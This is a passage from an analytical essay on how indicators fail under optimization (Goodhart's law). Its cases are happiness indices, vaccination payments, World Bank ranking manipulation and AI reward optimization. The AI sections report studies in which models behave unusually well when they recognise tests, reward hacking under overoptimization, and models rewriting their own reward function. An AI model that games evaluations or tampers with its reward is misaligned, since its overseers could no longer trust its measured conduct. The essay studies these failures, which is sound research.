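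It seems best to treat "adversarial" as a separate label that can apply to any of the other failures. A simple test is whether the discrepancy would have been different if nobody had known the regulator was using the indicator.

### Happiness as official policy

Politicians in several countries have said they want to make national happiness a policy goal. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, argue that this would ruin the measurement of happiness. They accept that surveys currently capture life satisfaction fairly well, because respondents answer truthfully and random influences such as the weather cancel out in the average. Once a government declares that its main aim is to raise a National Happiness Index, they expect citizens to answer strategically, with supporters of the government overstating their happiness and opponents understating it. They also expect the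 government to manipulate the index, because voters will now judge the government by it. They conclude that the index "can no longer be trusted" as a measure of how happy people are.

The premise about citizens is doubtful if people misreport only to influence policy. In a sample of 1,000, a respondent who answers 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by 0.007, about a ninth of the sampling error. A change that small is unlikely to affect any decision, so respondents have little reason to misreport, even if, as Frey and Gallus stress, doing so has no downside except perhaps a bad conscience.

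The premise is more plausible if people misreport to express themselves. Millions of people vote although a single vote almost never decides an election, and an angry opponent of the government might likewise enjoy answering 3. In the American experiment, a question about the direction of the country lowered life ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction, which shows that political feelings can affect the answers. Frey and Gallus offer no data on whether an official happiness target would have the same effect.

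They acknowledge that nobody can predict the direction of the distortion. If 40 percent of respondents support the government and add half a point, and 40 percent oppose it and subtract half a point, the average does not change. But if support then falls to 30 percent and opposition rises to 50, the index, now partly a measure of the government's popularity, drops by 0.1 although nobody's life has changed. That is more than the 0.06 by which Deaton expected the American recession to lower life ratings.

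Respondents have more reason to misreport when more depends on each answer. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, imagine a government that sends money to regions with low happiness scores, so that residents can attract support by understating their happiness. In a village with 25 respondents, a single false 0 in place of a 7 lowers the average by 0.28, and neighbours can agree to understate their happiness together. Frey and Stutzer also consider a court that awards accident victims more compensation if they are slow to adapt to their injuries. Each victim's payment would depend on their own report, and the incentive to exaggerate would be as strong as in any insurance claim. Frey and Stutzer see no reason to expect strategic answers in surveys with no link to a specific policy goal.

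The premise about governments is stronger. Frey and Gallus list many ways to manipulate the index. Officials could leave out prisoners and include tourists, follow up only with non-respondents who are likely to be happy, discard very low answers as insincere, or switch to a measure that gives better results. Some of these would have little effect. If 10 percent of people are unemployed and rate their lives 0.8 points below everyone else, leaving them all out raises the average by only 0.08. Changing the order of the questions can shift the average by several times as much.

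Governments have also manipulated economic statistics. Frey and Stutzer quote the economist Paul Gregg's finding that all but one of the many changes in the 1980s to how Britain counted unemployment lowered the count. *Happiness and Public Policies* (Frey, 2012) cites Argentina, where the official inflation rate was 9.7 percent and the real rate was about 24 percent. Frey and Gallus expect happiness to be easier to manipulate than these figures because it has no observable true value to check it against.

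That is only partly right. Nobody can check a respondent's true happiness, but a newspaper or university can cheaply ask a new sample the same question, and it would notice if the official average were half a point higher than its own. A trick like moving the political questions also raises the index only once. The ministry gets a jump of 0.6 this year, but next year's change will again reflect how people feel, so a government that wants a rise every year has to keep finding new tricks.

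These checks require a free press and independent researchers. Frey expects much more manipulation in dictatorships and doubts that a statistical office can be fully independent anywhere. He recommends several competing happiness indices from different groups, since a government would find it hard to control them all. But Frey and Stutzer point out that interest groups can also confuse voters by producing another index that suits them. The argument shows that a government would have the motive and the means to distort a happiness index, but not how large the distortion would be. It is much weaker for a democracy that publishes average life satisfaction as one statistic among many.

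### Payment for reported vaccinations

Payments for vaccination provide better evidence of how much agents distort an indicator. From 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received the third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP3). The indicator was the number of children reported as vaccinated, and the goal was the number who had actually received the vaccine.

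Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, used household surveys to estimate how many additional children were actually immunised. Across 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, they found that the gap between official and survey figures widened when a country joined Gavi's scheme, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for trends common to all of them. The 51 participating countries reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi paid out $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child in the survey-based estimate.

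According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries overstated their gains about fourfold, ten others overstated theirs more than twofold, and eight understated theirs. In Niger and Mali, official figures put coverage close to 100 percent, while surveys put it at about 50 percent. Lim said the team did not know exactly why the figures differed, but mentioned poor record-keeping in clinics and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

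The surveys also have errors. The Center for Global Development's blog post *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) notes that they rely on mothers' memories and may miss some vaccinations. It also criticizes Lim and colleagues for filling gaps in the data with complex and poorly described methods. It argues that greed does not easily explain why eight countries understated their gains, since officials inflating figures for money would not report too few vaccinated children.

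Comparing DTP3 with measles vaccine, which Gavi's reward did not cover, avoids some of these difficulties. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014) reports that over-reporting of DTP3 rose after the reward began, but over-reporting of measles vaccination did not. If bad memories or bad records explained the whole gap, it should have changed in much the same way for both vaccines. The finding comes from work by Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman, published as *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015). The estimated effect was modest, a 5 percent overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries, according to the Center for Global Development's research summary *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*.

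A later study, *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017), found no sign that officials inflated DTP3 figures more than those for other vaccines. It compared official figures with 71 surveys of children from 2009 to 2013. Official coverage was typically 27 percentage points too high for DTP3, and between 26 and 30 points too high across all the vaccines studied. The study counted only vaccinations recorded on a child's card, so lost cards probably explain part of these gaps.

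The two results can both be true. Sandefur and Glassman measured a change over time, which a comparison between vaccines in later years cannot detect. The incentive may also have weakened by then, since the reward scheme was defunct by 2014 (McQueston, *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*). Together, the studies suggest that the reward made the figures less accurate, but that most of the error had other causes. Ending the reward did not solve the problem. In 1999 the World Health Organization and UNICEF adjusted poor countries' own vaccination estimates by less than a percentage point on average, but by 2017 they were cutting them by six points. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* describes this trend but cannot explain it.

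The scheme's effect on the goal is also unclear, because some of the 7.4 million children would have received the vaccine without it. In *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*, Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared countries just above and just below the income limit for Gavi's support and found no increase in vaccination rates for cheap, existing vaccines. They note that the effect might be different in the poorest countries, and comparisons that include those countries have found large gains.

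Sandefur and Glassman describe a second form of misreporting, in which schools mislead the national government. When African countries abolished primary school fees, many replaced them with a per-pupil grant to schools. Before the change, official enrolment figures were about 2.4 percentage points higher than survey figures, and afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points. A ministry can therefore be the agent when it reports vaccinations to a donor and the regulator when it counts pupils. A donor that uses the ministry's figures can inherit distortions from both levels, and those from schools remain even if everyone in the ministry is honest.

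### Changing the score from inside

Agents can also work for the institution that produces the indicator. Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The ranking was not a moral indicator, but the evidence about it is unusually detailed. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm reviewed 80,000 of the roughly five million documents it collected from the Bank and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

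In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital. China had ranked 78th in the previous report and was about to fall to 85th. Its regulations had improved, but those of similar countries had improved more. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. Aides to the Bank's president asked the team what would happen if it added Hong Kong's data to China's, and the team answered that China would rise to 70th. The chief executive ruled this out for political reasons. The team then considered using data only from whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

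A small group eventually looked for items in China's data that were open to reasonable question and that they could change with little effect on other countries. One was a law on secured loans about which experts disagreed. Changing three items raised China's score by almost a point and returned it to 78th place. Machen and colleagues concluded that the pressure came from the president's aides and from the chief executive and an adviser. The adviser denied any role in the revision, and the chief executive denied asking the adviser to get involved, but the investigators found other witnesses more credible.

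The 2020 report contained similar changes. Staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved. They also left out three reforms by Azerbaijan, although the team had confirmed most of the reforms. After the Bank corrected the figures, Saudi Arabia was no longer the top improver and Azerbaijan was among the top ten, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

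These events do not fit neatly into either family of adversarial failure. Nobody offered the team a bonus for a high Chinese score, so the case lacks the deliberate incentive that produces cobra effects. Managers who controlled the indicator changed it to serve other goals, such as a successful round of fundraising. The case also shows how sensitive a ranking can be, since a change of less than one point in the underlying score moved China seven places.

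Machen and colleagues say their findings do not imply misconduct by government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' rankings. A separate panel that reviewed the report's methods in *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021) had heard of governments trying to manipulate their scores. *External review finds deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings* reports that the panel knew of several cases in which governments pressured the local lawyers and accountants who supplied the data.

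An outsider would have found these changes harder to detect than the false vaccination figures. Anyone can compare reported vaccinations with a household survey, but each change to China's data was defensible on its own. The irregularities came to light when employees reported them internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the first altered ranking. Eurodad's *How many scandals will it take for the World Bank to start doing rights not rankings?* reports that nine of the team's 15 members told internal investigators they had felt pressure to manipulate data. Many had kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. Protecting employees who speak up may therefore do more to prevent manipulation of such an indicator than improving the statistics.

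### Reforms for the sake of reputation

Governments also responded to *Doing Business* by changing their laws. When Narendra Modi became India's prime minister in 2014, he made 50th place an explicit target, and VoxEU's *The demise of Doing Business* warns that governments may write laws with the ranking in mind. Such a law can be worthless if it changes only what the ranking measures. But a government that pursues the ranking can still advance the goal behind it. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found that agencies in several countries began by pursuing the ranking and later carried out broader or deeper reforms that it did not measure.

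Indicators of women's inclusion raise the same issue. In *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights* (2022), Elin Bjarnegård and Pär Zetterberg argue that authoritarian governments adopt reforms such as parliamentary quotas partly to improve their reputations, and use the credit to draw attention away from rigged elections and human rights abuses. They call this "autocratic genderwashing". A donor who takes women's share of seats as a sign of democracy would then reward the wrong governments. In Rwanda, women hold more than 60 percent of the seats in the lower house, the highest share in the world, but one party dominates politics. The reforms can still help women. In *Quota Shocks* (2018), Amanda Clayton and Zetterberg studied 139 countries between 1995 and 2012 and found that public health spending rose after quotas brought many more women into parliament. Their sample includes democracies,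 so it is only indirect evidence about autocrats. An aid agency that cares about women's welfare should probably welcome such a quota but look elsewhere for evidence about elections.

### When the optimizer is the agent

An AI system can be both what a developer optimizes and an agent that responds to the indicator. A developer might measure a model's good conduct by the share of tests in which it behaves well, and a model that recognises tests can earn a high score without behaving as well elsewhere. If it misbehaves in 1 percent of the cases it recognises as tests and 10 percent of all others, and recognises four fifths of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 2.8 percent when the rate in real use is 10 percent. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that the model identified many of the company's alignment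 tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they reported that such actions became much rarer, but also that the models recognised tests more often after the training and that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The more often a model recognises tests and changes its conduct in them, the less useful its scores are for predicting its behaviour in real use. This can happen without the model having a hidden plan, because training that rewards good conduct in situations that look like tests can teach it to behave well mainly in those situations.

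## Which failures grow with stronger optimization and with new situations

People often blame a measure's failure on optimizing it too hard, which can mean any of three changes that affect the four failures unequally. Suppose a foundation funds the 60 highest-scoring of 200 surveyed towns. It may start funding only the highest-scoring one, which is a harder search among the same options. It may keep its old threshold but apply it to refugee camps, where nobody has ever compared survey scores with how people live. Or it may change nothing while the mayors who want its money hire cleverer advisers.

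| Failure | Harder search among the same options | Cases unlike those observed | More capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Grows, because top scores contain more error. If errors are normal, the true value still rises. | May grow, because errors can be larger than before and old corrections no longer fit. | Changes little, because skill does not alter chance errors. Agents can still exploit them, as by submitting the best of five surveys. |
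| Extremal | Grows once the search reaches scores that nobody has checked. | Grows most, because the relation between score and goal can differ even at ordinary scores. | Grows, because agents can bring about states that nobody could reach before. |
| Causal | Does not change, because choosing among options leaves them as they are. | May grow, because an intervention that helped in one place may raise only the score in another. | Could go either way, because agents learn more ways to raise the score alone and more ways to achieve the goal. |
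| Adversarial | Changes little unless agents learn of it. A stricter threshold then tempts different agents. | May grow, because new technology offers tricks that nobody has yet designed checks for. | Grows if the agents' goals differ from the regulator's, because they find more tricks and hide them better. |

A harder search can also lead to new cases when the options aren't limited to a fixed list. A foundation choosing from a list of 200 towns can only pick towns on that list, however strict it becomes, but someone who searches everything a policy or a computer program could produce will eventually find things nobody has seen before. Most of the experimental evidence is about open-ended search in AI, where researchers can define an artificial goal and so measure both the goal and the indicator.

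### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize a language model to get high scores from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the quality of the answers. Human judgments are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the goal. They then trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its judgments to serve as proxies.

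They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is pure selection. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the final distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n - (n - 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true reward was close to

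R = d(α - βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α - β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A large α means true reward rises quickly at first, and a large β means further optimization soon undoes the gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would do best with about 1,400 answers, for a gain of 1.25. With 60,000 answers the gain would be 1.16, and it would fall to zero at about 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

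Gao and colleagues then matched the curves to the four failures. True reward at first rises with d at a rate that depends on α, and they attribute the gap between this rate and the proxy score's to regressional failure. If errors were normal and independent and there were no other problem, true reward would keep rising with the proxy score. It fell instead, which they think is mainly due to extremal failure, so they treat β as mostly a measure of extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained the proxy, the proxy would favour length. Optimization would then lead to answers longer than any in those comparisons, where extra length no longer helps. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause a fall, and the curves alone do not rule them out.

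They expect causal failure to look like regressional failure in their data. In their example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a proxy that rewards length selects long answers that are no better. By Garrabrant's test, this failure is causal only if training makes the answers longer. Picking the longest of several finished answers is selection, so the fall in quality under best-of-n cannot be a causal failure.

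"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" sets adversarial failure aside because the models it studied were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy. It warns that its formulas might break down once models can manipulate it.

The formulas also suggest that fresh data reduces only some failures. If developers collect new judgments and retrain the proxy in k equal stages during optimization, the final reward under reinforcement learning rises by βd log k, given simplifying assumptions. The term with α does not change, so retraining reduces the extremal loss but not the regressional loss. A ministry could expect a similar benefit from rechecking its survey against people's lives after each reform, if it had a way to do so.

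### When optimization does no harm

Stronger optimization does not always reduce true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small artificial worlds, such as a grid to cross. For each world, they chose a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it less and less, then optimized the proxies with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure depends on the chosen proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real measures fail this way.

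Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a walker wants to go as far north as possible but follows a compass that points north-east. On open ground, each metre walked north-east gains 71 centimetres of north. Then a wall running from west-north-west to east-south-east blocks the way. The walker can now get further north-east only by following the wall east-south-east, and each metre gains 38 centimetres of north-east but loses 38 centimetres of north. The compass was just as wrong on open ground, but the walker still moved north there. Similarly, an agent that maximizes a proxy usually improves the goal until it reaches a limit on what is possible. Whether further optimization then improves or worsens the goal depends on the angle of that limit. A reversal is less likely the more the proxy resembles the goal.

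Later work found other patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that overestimates every option by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from -0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so optimization was useless but not harmful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the classic rise and fall in true reward also occurs with training methods that use no separate reward model.

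How far it is worth optimizing depends on how much data the proxy rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the gain is at most about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence and M is the number of relevant comparisons that people have made. Once K passes log M, further optimization adds nothing to this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Picking the best of n options has a divergence of about log n - 1, so the rule means, very roughly, that nobody should search through many more options than they have comparisons. Extra data helps only slowly. An increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments with language models, raises the limit by just 40 percent. The predicted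 dependence on M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gains they measured. By the same reasoning, a ministry that has checked its survey in 50 towns has weak grounds for using it to find the best of 50,000.

### Skill and exploitation

A more capable optimizer does not necessarily exploit an indicator more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and true reward peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial model for both. The larger model wrote better answers from the start but did not exploit the proxy more. The comparison covered only two sizes, and neither model could plan how to exploit the proxy.

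In the coding experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models exploited the gap between the automatic evaluator and the real task only above a certain size, and only once they could predict what the evaluator would accept. Training models to follow instructions improved this prediction, while safety training partly kept them from using it. *SpecBench* (2026) found a trend in the other direction. Strong and weak coding models did almost equally well on the tests they could see, but the stronger ones did better on hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though no model closed it completely.

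These results are compatible because a more capable agent is better at both doing the real task and tricking the evaluator. Which it does depends on its goals and on which is easier. A competent mayor might raise a town's score by reducing unemployment or by rearranging the survey, while an incompetent one could do neither.

The most extreme way for an agent to game its reward is to change the reward itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 percent of new cases, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. According to the review, the training was artificial and may have no counterpart in normal use.

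### How small a disagreement can be fatal

A proxy that is right almost everywhere can still lead to disaster if someone optimizes it without limit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who train an agent, check that its values are close enough to people's, and then let it optimize the world. The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach.

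| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but a strong optimizer will choose the crash. The general theorem assumes a finite number of states, N, with values between 0 and 1. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass any check that tolerates disagreement about a single state, a share of 1/N. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 states, so an agent could be right about more than 99.9999 percent of them and still prefer a crash to everything else. The check can tolerate more disagreement if people consider some states perfect, because an agent with catastrophic values must then also be wrong about each of those. If states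 vary continuously, no check short of perfect agreement is strict enough. The proof adds a very narrow spike to people's values at the worst state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how an omitted feature can fall to its minimum. Cross and colleagues prove that including every feature people care about does not guarantee safety either, because an agent can weigh the features differently than people do. They imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It may serve as many terrible meals as possible, because it values the extra meals more than any satisfaction it gives up. This can happen whenever people would hate some state in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. If a country could reach very high satisfaction only by abolishing autonomy, doing so might still maximize an index that included both.

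The theorems assume an optimizer with unlimited power, and they show that catastrophic values can pass the check, but not how often they would. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural.

A stronger optimizer is much more likely to find a rare error in its ratings. Suppose an agent wrongly gives its highest rating to just one of the 1,048,576 states, a crash, and picks the highest-rated state from a random sample. It picks the crash about once in 10,000 attempts with a sample of 100 states, and about 61 percent of the time with a million draws. A ministry that compares a dozen policies is much more like the agent that samples 100 states, unless the dozen come from someone who has already searched millions.

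### Why less capability can be better

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that lead to them, such as a target for average life satisfaction. It compares a robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second might rearrange the whole world to suit that objective, so the danger comes from its competence.

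Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's values an objective must contain before a fully capable agent can pursue it safely. In bits, it is

(1/p) × [v log(v/b) + (1 - v) log((1 - v)/(1 - b))],

with logarithms to base 2. Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and b is slightly more than the average value that results when an agent maximizes an unrelated objective. The number p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the objective must cover a long list of alternatives in case the best ones prove impossible.

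The size of the requirement depends heavily on b. If v is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that an agent might need millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured how rare good outcomes are among everything a superintelligent agent could do, so we cannot tell from the theorem whether the requirement is prohibitive.

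The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, that nobody corrects the objective later, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The last assumption is unrealistic for moral goals, since anyone who learns that torture is bad in one town can infer that it is bad in the next. A second theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes but still rules out inference from one group to another. Governments don't meet the first two assumptions, because they know little about the effects of their policies and voters can replace them. Current AI systems don't clearly meet them either. Developers often stop training early and then fix the model's parameters, so the model isn't explicitly maximizing anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe.

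Another of their results, Goldilocks' Law, explains how a flawed objective can be useful to a limited agent. A weak optimizer stays close to ordinary behaviour and chooses among actions that are all fairly safe. The objective only has to be right about these slightly more often than wrong. A strong optimizer leaves that range and looks for extreme outcomes that the objective may contain no information about. The theorem proves that for any amount of information, however small, an agent with some objective and some level of optimization pressure does better than an agent that knows nothing. It does not prove that a given objective has such a level, or give a way to find it.

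Two proposals deliberately limit optimization pressure. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which Cross and colleagues mention as a promising design, picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best, as if the foundation drew lots among the towns that passed its threshold. If it uses the top 1 percent, no option is more than 100 times as likely as under a random choice, so the mistaken crash among 1,048,576 states has a chance of at most about one in 10,000. However, the quantilizer usually misses the best option too. The second proposal, early stopping, ends optimization before the goal starts to fall. In the version by Karwowski and colleagues, a walker who knows that the compass is wrong by at most 45 degrees stops when a metre of walking gains less than 71 centimetres of north-east. This prevented every fall in their experiments but lost between 10 and 44 percent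 of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the walker also stops at walls that lead north. The rule requires a known limit on the proxy's error, which nobody can measure for welfare. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no one can locate the breaking point in advance.

### Moods that people can set

Suppose an implant lets people set their own mood and adds two points to the life satisfaction they report. If half of a town's people start using it, the town's average rises from 6 to 7. A foundation that accepts towns with an average of at least 7 will now accept this one, although the foundation has not searched any harder and nobody was trying to impress it. The implant has changed the relation between people's circumstances and their answers, even though 7 is an ordinary score.

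The same implant could also produce causal and adversarial failures. If a ministry hands it out to reach a target, the failure is causal, because the ministry is acting on an intermediary, as it would with cheerful reports about the economy. If a mayor hands it out to win a grant, the failure is also adversarial. Strong optimization makes both more likely, because an implant may well be cheaper than reducing unemployment, and a ministry that looks hard for cheap ways to raise the score will find it early.

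The survey would also stop working as a warning. If everyone kept their mood at the same level whatever happened, a factory closure would not affect the results. Statisticians could ask respondents whether they used an implant and report non-users separately, as long as there were enough of them. Someone who thinks welfare is simply pleasure might object that nothing has gone wrong, since the users do feel better.

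### Minds that can be copied

An indicator of inclusion usually counts individuals, and it works partly because producing a new individual takes a lot of time and resources. Digital minds with interests of their own, if they ever exist, might be easy to copy. Suppose a country has 1,000 of them and 100 have full rights, so the indicator is 10 percent. Each of the 100 then makes 80 copies, which inherit its rights. Now 8,100 of 9,000 minds have full rights. The indicator has risen to 90 percent, but the situation of the 900 minds without full rights has not changed.

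This could happen without any optimization, if minds with rights found it easier to pay for copies. A government with a target of 90 percent could also do it on purpose, and copying might be much easier than persuading parliament to change the law. Publishing the number of minds without rights alongside the percentage would reveal the problem, because copying leaves that number at 900. Publishing both would not help if the government deleted those 900 minds, because the percentage would rise to 100 and the number would fall to zero.

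If each copy of a mind has a vote, a party could win an election by copying its supporters. If all the copies share one vote, a mind loses political power by being copied, even if the copies later lead separate lives and come to disagree. We can't apply "one person, one vote" until we decide how many persons the copies are. Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence, because eighty-one copies that reason identically provide no more independent judgment than one.

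### Persuasion by AI

AI systems can already change opinions on a large scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also better at getting people to make real donations to charity.

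Hiding the purpose of a conversation may help a persuader. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before, and found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on every issue. A chatbot that argued covertly during conversations about other things would have this advantage but less time to make its case, so it might be more or less persuasive than an open one.

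Persuasion this strong could change the consensus indicator considerably. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested shifted attitudes by about 13 points in all. If 60 percent of people agreed with a claim and such an AI talked to everyone, agreement might rise to about 73 percent, assuming that each point of attitude change added a point of agreement. A government or company with a popular chatbot could run such a campaign at little cost. Because everyone would be talking to the same model, they would also share its mistakes, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had thought separately.

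The campaign might still bring people closer to what they would think in Kitcher's ideal conversation if the chatbot gave them good reasons, but there is some evidence against expecting this. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, researchers checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots and found that arguments packed with facts were the most persuasive, but that the more information they contained, the less accurate they tended to be. A developer who trained a chatbot only to produce agreement could therefore end up with one that misleads people more. An ethics council using the resulting agreement as evidence would have to examine what the chatbot told people, because a poll cannot distinguish those who learned a relevant fact from those who believed a false claim.

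## What the goal is when the moral concept is contested

An ethics council can find out what a chatbot told people, but it must also decide what would make their agreement justified, and competent people disagree about that. The same problem arises with welfare and equality. The calculations so far gave every town one true level of welfare, G, as if it were a physical quantity that better instruments would eventually reveal.

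### Height, temperature and welfare

Anyone with a tape measure can check a basketball player's height. Nobody can see temperature, and early thermometers often disagreed, but the people who built them believed they were measuring a single quantity. They used the instruments and the theory to correct each other until good thermometers gave nearly the same reading.

Welfare can't be observed directly, and people also disagree about what it is. Suppose people in one town do dull work but are satisfied with what they have achieved, while people in another enjoy their days more but wish they had done more with their lives. Even a perfect record of every feeling and judgment in both towns would not show which has higher welfare, because that depends on whether welfare is satisfaction or pleasure.

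Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described disputes of this sort. If someone says that a picture is painted in oils and a critic says it is tempera, both normally agree on what painting in oils is, and a chemist could settle the matter. For some other concepts, people do not agree on how the word should be used. Gallie thought that these concepts lead to endless disputes that are genuine, although argument cannot resolve them.

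Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, discusses Gallie's seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. Equality seems to meet most of them. It is a term of approval with several parts, such as votes, pay and influence, and people describe it differently depending on which part they put first. Its use can change with circumstances, and each side knows that others contest its own use. The other two conditions are that the rival uses go back to a shared original example and that competition between them can improve the concept. Pennanen thinks that attempts to prove such concepts exist have arguably failed, and traces the disputes to how people use a concept to persuade one another, not to any special structure in the concept. A ministry does not need to settle this, because its indicator has a problem either way.

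Many contested moral concepts are also thick, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example that calling someone courageous praises them and describes them as willing to face risk, whereas calling them good praises them with little description. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) applies Elizabeth Anderson's three conditions for a thick concept to well-being. First, people use facts to apply the concept, as when parents watch a child's behaviour to see if the child is well. Second, applying it supports conclusions about what to do. Third, people's interests and values determine what falls under it. Because of this third condition, a survey team cannot define well-being by observation alone.

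A thick concept need not cause much trouble for measurement. Cruelty is thick, but hardly anyone disputes that torturing a cat for fun is cruel, and a count of such cases would not depend much on anyone's theory. Trouble arises when many cases are disputed or when someone uses the indicator to choose between the disputed ones.

### Can data show that a scale measures welfare?

Psychologists usually defend their questionnaires by checking that the scores behave as existing knowledge suggests they should, a process called construct validation. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, for example, asks people how much they agree with five statements about their lives. In the original 1985 study, a single factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the answers. The scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois also correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active they were and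 how much they still directed their own learning.

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) approve of construct validation in principle, which resembles the way physicists developed thermometers. They object that in practice researchers rely on statistics and avoid asking what welfare is. They imagine two scales, A and B, that both correlate with money, friendship, health and work. Scores on A depend more on friendship, and scores on B more on money. Both sets of correlations look plausible, so both scales would pass validation, but a ministry choosing between a cash grant and a programme against loneliness might decide differently depending on which scale it used.

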